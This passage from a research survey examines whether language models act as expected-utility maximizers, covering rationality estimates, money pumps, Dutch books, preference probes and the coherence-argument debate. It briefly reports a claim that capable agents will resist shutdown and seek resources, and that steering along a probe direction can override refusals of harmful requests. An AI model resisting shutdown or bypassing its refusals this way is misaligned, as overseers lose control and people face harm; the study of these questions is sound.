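The value of η depends on the agent's beliefs and utilities, and Helzner tested whether choices can reveal α, the beliefs and the utilities. In simulations with known answers, the method estimated α precisely but gave little information about beliefs or utilities. An insurance investigator, for example, might examine a claim because fraud is likely or because fraud would be costly. A probability of 0.8 and a utility of 0.5 give the same product as a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 1, so the choice looks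 the same.

The agent's beliefs play no part in gambles with stated probabilities, and Helzner proved that adding these gambles makes utilities identifiable in principle, meaning that unlimited data would reveal them. But with realistic amounts of data, the gambles narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1 percent compared with the same number of ordinary choices, and they didn't improve the estimate of α.

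The estimate of α can be precise even when the estimates of the utilities are not. A single choice between two options depends only on α multiplied by the difference in expected utility, so an α of 4 with a difference of 0.5 gives the same probabilities as an α of 20 with a difference of 0.1. Over many choices, the assumed distribution of beliefs and utilities limits how large the differences can typically be, which narrows the range of plausible values for α. The estimate therefore depends on those assumptions and on the set of problems. For this reason, Helzner supports comparisons of α only within one experimental design, not a general ranking of language models by rationality.

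A low α can mean that an agent makes random mistakes or that it reliably follows a rule other than expected utility, because the formula treats every departure from expected utility as noise. Helzner notes that the model has the wrong form for testing ambiguity aversion.

Helzner illustrated the method with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At several temperatures, each model chose which insurance claims to investigate and chose between bets on urns with partly unknown contents. Temperature is the setting that most directly controls randomness in a model's output. If it only adds noise, the measured sensitivity α should fall as temperature rises. Helzner found a structured effect of temperature on α in two of the four combinations of model and task, and not enough evidence for one in the other two.

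### Scoring models by violations of the axioms

Andrews proposes scoring language models by their violations of choice axioms, and possibly penalizing those violations during training. Scoring requires no correct answers or human ratings, since a computer can generate the problems and check the responses against one another. The scores come from theorems that give the exact conditions under which a rational agent could have made a finite set of choices. If a model's choices satisfy these conditions, no further test of the same choices could show them to be irrational.

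Two of the proposed scores are the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book and the shortfall of Afriat's index from 1. The third tests subjective expected utility, using a condition Echenique and Saito published in 2015. The model divides a budget between assets that each pay $1 in one state of the world. The condition holds exactly when one set of beliefs and one concave utility function for money can explain every purchase.

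For example, suppose an asset that pays $1 if a coin lands heads costs $2, and one that pays $1 on tails costs $1. A buyer spends $100 to receive $40 on heads or $20 on tails. A risk-averse buyer would choose the larger payoff on heads, at twice the price, only if they thought heads was at least twice as likely as tails. Later both assets cost $1, and the same buyer spends $40 to receive $10 on heads or $30 on tails, which implies that they think tails is at least as likely as heads, so no fixed belief about the coin fits both purchases. Afriat's index is still a perfect 1, because the buyer couldn't have afforded the first set of assets at the time of the second purchase.

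Andrews measures the size of such a violation by ignoring increasingly large differences between payoffs until the conflict disappears. A payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by E, and the score is the largest E from 0 to 1 for which the purchases pass. Here the payoffs of $40 and $20 stop counting as different when E is 0.5, so the penalty, 1 − E, is also 0.5. Unlike the distance that Echenique, Imai and Saito calculate from adjusted beliefs, this penalty changes smoothly with the payoffs a model chooses, so it is more suitable for training.

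According to Andrews, nobody appears to have run this kind of test on a language model yet. It would have an advantage over the studies by Tak and colleagues and by Wang, Li and Chen, because it requires neither an instruction about what to maximize nor a choice of formula for the utility function. It also avoids the noise scale, since it infers utilities from prices and payoffs instead of from how often a model changes its answer. Random variation would still count as a violation. So would answering the same problem differently when it is reworded, which Andrews thinks the test should count.

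However, a perfect score is not hard to achieve. A model that always bought equal payoffs in every state would pass at any set of prices, because its purchases would reveal nothing about its beliefs. Andrews also points out that a model could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs or goals, and that the test would penalize ambiguity aversion, which some people consider reasonable. The test covers only monetary payoffs, so even a more demanding version would not show whether the same model weighs the lives, policies and asteroid impacts in the Thurstonian fits by their expected utility.

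## What a good fit says about exploitability

A language model that trades can lose money for several reasons. It may make random errors around a stable ranking. Its majority choices may form a cycle, so that it repeats a losing series of swaps. Or its choices may depend on an offer's wording or on which option comes first, so that a trader can change the answer by changing the prompt. High fit accuracy limits the number of cycles, but it is a poor guide to how much money random errors lose. It also hides the effect of presentation order, because researchers usually average over both orders before calculating accuracy.

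### The cost of random errors

Suppose an agent values a mug and a pen equally, and we measure its utilities in dollars. It owns the mug, and a dealer offers to swap it for the pen for a fee f. Under Thurstone's model, the agent accepts whenever the pen's utility draw exceeds the mug's by more than f. If the difference between the draws has a standard deviation of s, this happens with probability Φ(−f/s), so the agent's expected loss per offer is

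f·Φ(−f/s).

If s is $4, the agent accepts a $1 fee 40 percent of the time, for an average loss of 40 cents per offer. It accepts a $3 fee 23 percent of the time, for an average loss of 68 cents, and an $8 fee only 2 percent of the time, for an average loss of 18 cents. The dealer earns the most by charging about 0.75s, which costs the agent about 0.17s per offer. The maximum loss is the same for a choice between unequal options.

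The dealer can cause this loss with only two items and no cycle. Once the agent has the pen, the dealer can charge another fee to swap it back. If each swap costs $3, the agent loses about $68 on average over 100 offers.

Fits to outcomes described in text don't give s in dollars, but the portfolio experiment by Buchanan and Foster allows a rough estimate in percentage points of return. They estimated that one extra point of risk-adjusted return raised the log-odds of choosing a portfolio by 0.381 for GPT-4o and 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B. Buchanan and Foster's model has logistic noise, so the expected loss per offer peaks at 0.28 divided by that increase, which is about 0.7 points for GPT-4o and 0.2 for Gemma at a temperature of 1. A dealer would get that much from GPT-4o by charging about 3.4 points, which GPT-4o would accept 22 percent of the time. These estimates assume that the models would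 respond to a fee as they do to a lower return.

Whether the agent loses anything depends on whether the fluctuations are real changes in what it values. Someone who pays to swap tea for coffee in the morning and pays again to swap back in the afternoon may want different drinks at different times. If the agent does value the new item more whenever it accepts, then with a fee of 0.75s per swap it gets an average benefit of 0.30s per offer and pays an average of 0.17s in fees, a net gain of 0.13s. It is harder to argue that a language model's values have changed when the variation comes from the random selection of tokens. If the model is trading for someone else, that person's values determine whether the swap was worth the fee.

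### Majorities remove errors but preserve cycles

Taking the majority of many answers removes most random error. If a model chooses x over y 60 percent of the time, a majority of 101 independent answers will favor x about 98 percent of the time. For one-token answers, setting the temperature to zero gives the same result as taking the majority of unlimited samples.

Taking the majority of repeated answers also protects a model against a dealer who keeps offering the same bad trade. A model that accepts the trade 5 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance of accepting it at least once in 45 offers. If it decided each offer by a majority of 101 answers, it would almost never accept.

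But if the majority choices form a cycle, the same procedure makes an agent follow it more reliably. The adviser with three rotating rankings makes each choice in the cycle two-thirds of the time. If an agent with those probabilities answered each offer once, it would accept all three swaps 30 percent of the time. If it took the majority of 101 answers to each offer, it would accept all three more than 99.9 percent of the time. Tests have found majority cycles in some language models, although position bias may explain part of that evidence.

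### Random pairs and chosen pairs

Fit accuracy is an average over randomly drawn pairs, but a hostile trader can choose which pairs to offer. If a fit is 98 percent accurate over all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, it mispredicts 2,495 of them. A trader offering pairs at random would offer a mispredicted pair once every 50 offers on average, but a trader who knew which pairs were mispredicted could offer only those.

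The mispredicted pairs may not be worth much to the trader. In a ranking of 500 outcomes, 2,485 pairs are within five places of each other, so nearly all the errors could be between close neighbors, which the trader could charge very little to swap. But some errors could be between outcomes that are far apart, and a single reversal of that kind completes many cycles.

A trader can find a cycle with relatively few queries. About 2.5 percent of triads were cyclic for GPT-4o in the study by Mazeika and colleagues. At that rate, a trader testing random triads would need about 40 of them to find a cycle, or 2,400 queries with 20 answers per pair, compared with about 179,000 queries for the Thurstonian fit. The trader would still have to recheck the cycle, since it might be a sampling error. The trader could also use a fit with separate variances to identify the pairs with the largest s, where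 random errors cause the largest losses.

Forecasting provides direct evidence that average accuracy can hide large differences in worst-case loss. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. They calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee at those probabilities. In one set of answers, a model gave 40.00 percent to one range, 38.33 percent to the next, and 81.67 percent to the two combined. Betting on the two separate ranges and against the combined one guarantees a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

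The models were about equally accurate, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. But the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More accurate models still tended to be more coherent (a rank correlation of 0.91). Asking more questions can never reduce the guaranteed profit, because the bettor can ignore any that don't help. Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody could trade on these forecasts, so the profits measure incoherence rather than financial returns. This incoherence is in the models' beliefs rather than their preferences.

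*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training against such a bettor. A small network would search for guaranteed profits in a language model's stated probabilities, and training would penalize the language model for any that the network found. This would target the worst case directly, unlike a fit tested on random pairs.

### Weak and strong money pumps

Even if a fit predicted every majority choice correctly, some money pumps would remain possible. *Money pumping* (Armstrong, 2009) distinguishes strong money pumps from weak ones. A strong money pump returns both sides to where they started, except for the fees, before any lottery pays out, so the trader can repeat it until the agent has no money left. A weak money pump also leaves the agent with what it would have had without trading, minus the fees, but one or more lotteries pay out along the way, so the trader needs a new lottery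 to repeat it.

Armstrong proved that an agent with consistent, complete and continuous preferences is immune to strong money pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. If its preferences are transitive, the agent is immune to weak money pumps if and only if they also satisfy independence.

A trader can turn the Allais choices into a weak money pump. Suppose someone who makes the usual choices holds a ticket with a 25 percent chance of winning $3,000. Before the draw, the trader offers to change the prize to an 80 percent chance of $4,000 for $1. They accept because they prefer the resulting 20 percent chance of $4,000 overall. If the ticket loses, they are $1 poorer than if they had refused. If it wins, they would rather have $3,000 for certain than the 80 percent chance of $4,000, so they pay another $1 to change the prize back. They then have the original prize but are $2 poorer.

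A Thurstonian model can fit these choices almost perfectly, so its transitive predictions rule out strong money pumps but not weak ones.

Armstrong notes that an agent that looks ahead can avoid this kind of pump. He also assumes that preferences don't reverse when someone merely rephrases the options, since preferences that do are certainly exploitable. In a comment on the post, he adds that anyone whose utilities change "for no valid reason" is completely open to money pumps.

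### Choices that depend on the prompt

Language models often violate that assumption about rephrasing. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In separate sessions, each model chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, and named a selling price for each gamble. The model's choice and prices implied different rankings 48.4 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 percent at the highest. Usually the model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern psychologists first found in people in the 1970s.

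Random error explains only part of the disagreement between choices and prices. If a model chooses the safer gamble in 80 percent of answers but prices it higher in only 35 percent, its choices and prices must disagree at least 45 percent of the time, however we pair them. In the experiment, this minimum averaged 34.2 percent at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1 percent at the highest. More reasoning reduced the total disagreement by about 18 percentage points, but the minimum by only about 7.

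Such a model might be open to a money pump. Suppose it prices the safer gamble at $4 and the riskier one at $6, but chooses the safer one when asked directly. A trader could buy the safer gamble from it for $4, sell it the riskier one for $6, and then swap the two for free. The model would end up with the safer gamble again and $2 less. The experiment doesn't show that this would work, because it measured only selling prices, and a model might refuse to buy a gamble at its own selling price.

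Other changes to the prompt can also affect prices and choices:

- **Language.** In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), researchers measured how much money models would accept in return for an inconvenience. Switching the prompt from English to another language nearly always raised the amount, in some cases by about a hundredfold.
- **Irrelevant options.** Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, which changed the models' odds of choosing between those two. On their index, 1 means no change, and Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. They found that this mainly affects how strongly a model favors an option, and changes the choice only when the model is close to indifferent.
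- **Position.** Buchanan and Foster argue that position bias between identical portfolios costs nothing, since the model gets the same portfolio either way. That would no longer be true if one of them came with a fee and the bias was strong enough to outweigh it.

In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) had language models set prices in simulated markets with two or three competing firms. They varied the number format and the order of the competitors, or added commentary on the market, without changing the underlying numbers. Commentary with a positive or negative tone had the largest effect. It changed the firms' profits and how much consumers gained from their purchases, and larger models were not consistently more resistant. These results show that wording can cost a model money, but the simulation didn't include a series of trades that returns the model to its starting point.

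### What else a money pump needs

An agent with cyclic preferences won't necessarily pay at every step. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* describes an agent that always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, but won't pay even the smallest amount for any of these swaps. It would go around the cycle for free any number of times without losing anything. For practical purposes, it is almost the same as an agent that is indifferent between the three options.

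A forced choice between A and B doesn't show whether a model would pay for the one it picks. Adding a $1 fee creates a new option, B minus $1, which has to be tested separately. In Buchanan and Foster's study, whenever one portfolio in a pair had both a higher return and a lower risk, all 12 models favored it. They may respond to a fee just as reliably, in which case a small fee could be enough to stop a swap between two nearly equal options.

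If the fees are small, the trader also has to repeat the offers many times to make a substantial profit. This is easier if the model has no record of earlier trades, because a model with a record may detect that it is about to buy back something it sold two trades ago. Starting a new session for each offer removes that record, but the model's losses still add up as long as its money and goods carry over.

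A trader who keeps records across sessions therefore has information that the model lacks. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes money pumps and Dutch books as exploitation by a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent does. Under that condition, the agent's loss can be blamed on its preferences rather than on missing information. A money pump that worked only across separate sessions would still be a practical problem, but it would be weaker evidence that the model is irrational in the sense of the original argument.

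### Claims that language models can be pumped

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the architecture of language models guarantees that they can be money-pumped. They choose the words most likely to follow a prompt, which is different from choosing the most valuable action. In Goldstein's hypothetical example, a model's answers reflect four possible rankings of three actions:

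| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

The model then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with 60 percent probability. If it always gives its most probable answer, its choices form a cycle every time. Goldstein adds that if the same probabilities apply when it is offered each swap for a small price, such a model will accept all three and lose money.

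The example is possible, but it doesn't show that a majority cycle must occur. Thurstone's model is a counterexample to Goldstein's claim that a cycle must exist somewhere once a model spreads its probability over enough rankings. It gives every ranking some probability, but its majority choices never form a cycle. Goldstein's argument works better for a model that samples its answers. If such a model sometimes ranks A above B and sometimes B above A, it may pay for a swap in each direction. But this loss comes from random error, and taking the majority of many answers would largely remove it. Goldstein acknowledges that the size of the problem depends on how much the rankings disagree.

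Goldstein also argues that these failures aren't noise around expected-utility maximization, because a model's token probabilities fully explain its answers. But the two explanations are compatible, because token sampling is itself a random utility model. "Utility plus noise" accurately describes the same process if the token scores follow a single ranking across different prompts, which has to be tested experimentally.

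Goldstein accepts that memory could solve the problem. If all the offers come in one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and make its later ones consistent with them. Goldstein compares this to resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to an earlier decision even when its current preferences favor something else. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects resolute choice as a defense of cyclic preferences. But that dispute is about what rationality requires, and a model that refused the last trade would keep its money either way.

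Goldstein sees a possible safety benefit, since people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system. Keeping conversations short would help, because the system would have less chance to make its choices consistent. But a system that kept its own record of trades could avoid this, and dishonest traders could exploit the same weakness in models that manage money for ordinary users.

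### The missing experiment

Andrews cites a 2025 conference paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper as showing that language models with intransitive preferences are directly exploitable, because one can construct money pumps against them. One can construct a money pump from a model's stated preferences without getting the model to pay at each step, and Andrews mentions only the construction when summarizing the paper. There appears to be no other published experiment in which researchers offered a language model a series of priced trades around a cycle and counted what it lost. So far, researchers have mostly inferred exploitability from separate answers rather than measured it.

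Language models have traded with real money, but not in a way that tests for preference cycles. Tangermann's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* describes how Anthropic had Claude run a vending kiosk in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* with a starting balance of $1,000. Claude bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. This is not evidence of a money pump, because bad purchases can also ruin an agent with transitive preferences.

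Economists have run money-pump experiments on people, imposing losses on participants whose choices were inconsistent with the prices they stated. These inconsistencies often became less common as participants gained experience. A similar experiment on a language model could start with a preference cycle that persists across many samples, then offer each swap for a fee, both in separate sessions and in one conversation. Comparing the two would show how much memory of earlier trades helps the model avoid losses.

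The researchers would also need a control group of transitive triads with similar choice probabilities, since random errors cause some losses there too. Any additional loss on the cyclic triads would then come from the cycle. If the model also chose what to buy at varying prices, they could calculate its total money pump. Lanier and colleagues proved that this equals the model's smallest total departure from utility maximization.

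## What a good fit says about maximizing behavior

Calling a language model a utility maximizer can mean that some utility function represents the model's choices, that the model acts to bring about whatever the function ranks highest, or that the model computes something like a utility for each option and chooses on that basis.

A good fit to pairwise answers directly shows only that a utility function can represent those answers. If we told a model to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, a utility function would predict its choices perfectly, but nobody would expect the model to work toward the outcomes it picked. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five models rank possible recipients of donations, once by preference and once alphabetically. The alphabetical rankings were nearly perfect and had no correlation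 with the preference rankings.

### Answers to open questions

Mazeika and colleagues also asked questions without listing any options. One question asked which single painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They counted how often the model picked the option with the highest fitted utility. That share rose with model scale and exceeded 60 percent for the largest models.

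The ranking therefore carries over, at least in part, to another kind of question. But the study gives no chance rate, and guessing would score 50 percent with two answers and 10 percent with ten. Guessing is also too easy a baseline, since a model might name the most famous painting in both formats simply because that painting appears most often in the training data. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, so a better baseline would be how often one model's answers match another model's top-ranked option.

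The highest achievable score may also be well below 100 percent. If the top painting beats its closest rival in 70 percent of pairwise answers, a random utility model predicts that free-text answers will name it at most 70 percent of the time, because it must also beat every other painting.

An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B comes closer to a causal test. Mazeika and colleagues trained the model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on test questions from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Its free-text answers then named the top-utility option 30.0 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent before. If the training reversed some rankings and the free-text answers changed to match, the rankings and answers probably have a common source. But the rate would also stay about the same if the training barely affected how the model ranked the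 options in the open questions.

### Valuing means to an end

An agent that pursues an outcome should also value whatever makes that outcome more likely. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. Suppose, for example, that working hard leads to a promotion 70 percent of the time and not working hard leads to one 20 percent of the time. If a promotion is worth 2 and no promotion is worth −1, working hard is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, and not working hard is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. The researchers looked for the two end-state values that best explained all four fitted utilities. The remaining error was smaller for more capable models.

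A small error alone would prove little, because a model that rated all four states equally would fit any probabilities perfectly. The researchers therefore substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The error stayed high, so the utilities seem to follow the usual causal links between events.

A model could produce this pattern without planning, though. People generally write about hard work with approval, and a model that learned this attitude would rank hard work above idleness without considering where either leads. The control doesn't rule this out. If the prompts stated the unrealistic probabilities, the high error even counts against planning, because an agent that valued hard work only as a means should have changed its ranking. Changing the end state would be more informative. If the promotion came with a serious drawback, the utility of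 working hard should fall for a model that plans.

### Predicting utilities from activations

The linear probes that Mazeika and colleagues trained on models' activations predict the fitted utilities well in large models. This shows that the activations contain information about the ranking, but not that the model uses this information when it chooses. Activations also contain information about what a text describes, such as whether it involves death or money, and a weighted sum of such features could predict utilities even if the model's choices depended on something else.

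Two useful baselines for a probe of a model's own preferences are a probe on a separate model that only encodes the meaning of text, and a probe trained to predict someone else's ranking, such as a simulated politician's. If the probe for someone else's ranking did equally well, the original probe's success would not be evidence of a representation specific to the model's own preferences.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* compares probes that predict a model's utilities with a text-encoder baseline, and also reports a causal test. The probes' predictions correlated with held-out utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B, and both probes beat the baseline. When Gemma had an evil persona, its probe scored harmful tasks above benign ones, while the text-encoder probe still scored the benign tasks higher.

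For the causal test, the researchers added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for the first task and subtracted it from those for the second. As they varied the strength from negative to positive, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The probe generalized best at layer 32, but steering had its largest effect at layer 23.

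This is good evidence that an internal evaluation affects Gemma's choices between tasks, but it doesn't show that Gemma maximizes a utility function. The same probe separates true statements from false ones, and steering along its direction can override refusals of harmful requests, so the direction may represent a broad sense of good and bad. Removing the direction would test whether Gemma's choices stay consistent without it. Repeating the experiment with lotteries would test whether the evaluation behaves like expected utility.

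### From stated preferences to actions

Slama and colleagues used pairwise questions to measure five models' preferences among 72 recipients, then gave the same models other tasks in separate queries. The table shows how closely the models' behavior followed their preference rankings.

| Behavior | Correlation with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | 0.94 to 0.98 |
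| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to give advice about a recipient | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly to win money for a recipient | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, no positive relationship in three |
| Completing complex agentic tasks | No significant effect in any model |

The correlation is highest when the models advise someone which of two recipients to support, which is nearly the same choice as in the original question. The prompt for this task also described the decision as subjective, which may have implicitly allowed the models to use their own preferences. On the reading questions, even the two models with a clear correlation were only slightly more accurate for the recipients they preferred.

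*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a more direct test of effort. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a contest in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the text won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Language models then judged the texts without seeing the outcomes. Across 8,400 pairs, the text for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

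The models could write better when explicitly told to make an effort, and the resulting texts won 76.8 percent of comparisons with texts written without that instruction. But a larger gap in utility between the two outcomes did not improve the writing, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a contest with no stated outcome.

Perhaps the models didn't believe that the sponsor existed. They did respond somewhat to the stakes, since texts written to fund a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with texts whose prompt named no cause. This could reflect a trained aversion to assisting harm rather than a calculation about what the money would do. The experiment is strong evidence that these rankings don't motivate effort in such contests, but weaker evidence about situations where a model's actions have real consequences.

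Wang and colleagues let models write about anything they liked, then created questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to ones that people had asked online, and the models had to carry out the tasks they chose. The result suggests that a model's choices are related to its unprompted behavior, but it doesn't show that a model would give anything up to get the task it prefers.

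According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), researchers increasingly use detailed scenarios instead of survey-style questions, because stated preferences often differ from behavior. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, compares the general principles that models state with their choices in specific situations. Wang and colleagues object that these situations, such as a trolley heading toward five people, are still hypothetical.

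Giving models something to gain creates a different problem, because they may act only to get the reward. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), models could earn coins through actions that might conflict with their preferences about content. The paper acknowledges that some models may simply have been collecting coins, but argues that all of them would then have behaved alike, and they didn't. But differences in planning ability could also explain that variation.

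In strategic games, the outcome also depends on what other players do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts to give agents 24 different sets of preferences, then estimated those preferences both from the agents' answers to standard questions and from their play. The answers didn't consistently account for how the agents played.

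### Fitting costs to medical decisions

A utility function fitted to a model's decisions can describe them better than the model's own account does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models medical cases and let them diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate query, each model estimated the probability of disease. The researchers then calculated which relative weights on a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral best explained the decisions.

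Suppose a false diagnosis costs 1, a missed case costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5, and the probability of disease is 30 percent. The expected cost is 0.7 for diagnosing the disease, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so an agent that minimizes expected cost will defer.

The fitted costs predicted between 61 and 82 percent of each model's decisions, while the costs the models reported when asked about the task in general predicted between 24 and 58 percent. The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. Still, the difference was very large for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, at 82 versus 24 percent. A high match can also mean little, since some models deferred almost every time in some medical areas.

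When the researchers added a model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the match rose to between 85 and 100 percent, and the models became more decisive. An agent that was already minimizing expected cost would have no reason to change its decisions after reading its own estimate. These models may follow the rule only when the prompt supplies the numbers. Yamin and colleagues note that their method describes only observable behavior, not the mechanism that produces it.

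### The dispute over coherence arguments

Some researchers expect capable systems to become maximizers even if current ones are not. In their coherence argument, they claim that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will, or could, follow a dominated strategy, which is worse than some available alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in no such way. They assume that sufficiently capable agents will avoid dominated strategies, and conclude that these agents will look like expected-utility maximizers. Supporters of the argument often add that such agents will seek resources and resist being shut down.

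In 2007, Steve Omohundro argued that one could derive the vNM theorem from the absence of exploitable weaknesses rather than from axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that many different theorems point to expected utility as the structure of competent choice.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that none of the theorems usually cited supports the first step:

- The vNM theorem, and similar theorems by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey, connect axioms to a utility function without mentioning dominated strategies.
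- Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences.
- The complete class theorem connects undominated policies to expected utility, but assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley considers completeness the weak point. Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, but can't compare B with either. It might swap A for B, then B for A−, and end up worse off. But its preferences don't require it to accept either swap, and it can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

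This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent knows all the offers in advance, plans ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turns down A, and the policy then makes it choose C over B, although it prefers B. The policy excludes B only if B is worse than A, so by transitivity C is also worse than A. But then everything available later was worse than A, and an agent that planned ahead would have kept A.

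The problem affects the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

One critic responds with a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid. Suppose also that it never loses money overall on a series of swaps that returns it to its starting point. If it would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to go from C back to A, or it would lose money on the three swaps. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than expected utility requires. The theorem also assumes completeness, by giving every swap a price.

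The critic also argues that informal summaries of theorems normally leave out some conditions, so omitting completeness is not a serious error. Much of this disagreement is about how to read earlier writers. Both sides doubt that completeness can be assumed without argument, and both accept that an argument for AI risk also needs some reason to expect AI systems to have goals.

Another difficulty for Thornley's reply is that the policy requires memory. A language model that answers each offer in a new session has no record of what it has turned down. An agent with memory will refuse to trade B for A− after giving up A for B, just as if it preferred B to A−. As it turns down more options, its behavior could increasingly resemble that of an agent with complete preferences.

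Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, defends a weaker claim that doesn't depend on such a theorem. If an agent's conflicting preferences make it do worse by its own standards, it has a reason to resolve the conflict. Incoherence therefore creates pressure toward coherence, without guaranteeing that the agent will become coherent. The strength of this pressure depends on how often the conflict leads to losses, and Grace acknowledges that the situations where it would may never arise.

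The lower cycle rates of more capable models are consistent with such pressure, but they have other possible explanations, such as weaker position bias. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.67 for choices between questions and −0.60 after they excluded models with strong position bias. For occupational tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25 across 13 models, which is indistinguishable from zero.

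### Near-transitivity and completeness

Low cycle rates show that a model's present choices among outcomes that are certain are nearly transitive, which is one premise of a coherence argument. They provide no evidence that the model would avoid dominated strategies in a series of trades, and they don't test whether its preferences are complete.

If a model can't compare two options and picks one at random, the Thurstonian fit treats them as about equally good. If it instead follows an arbitrary but fixed habit, such as always favoring the option that involves animals, the fit treats the result as a strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues interpret high average confidence as emerging completeness, but a model could show high average confidence and still be unable to compare many of the pairs.

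Slightly improving one option would help to reveal pairs that can't be compared, but noise complicates the test. A child might always choose a bicycle with a bell over one without, and do the same with ponies, but hardly be able to decide between any bicycle and any pony. The child may be unable to compare the two kinds of gift, or may have a complete ranking that changes from one choice to the next as bicycles or ponies become more appealing. A language model's choices could be ambiguous in the same way.

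Tak and colleagues let models answer "Indifferent", but didn't use that answer to look for options that a model can't compare. When a model gives that answer, researchers could improve one option by an amount that the model reliably notices, then ask again. If the model still declined to choose for many pairs, no expected-utility function would represent its preferences, however few cycles its forced choices contained.
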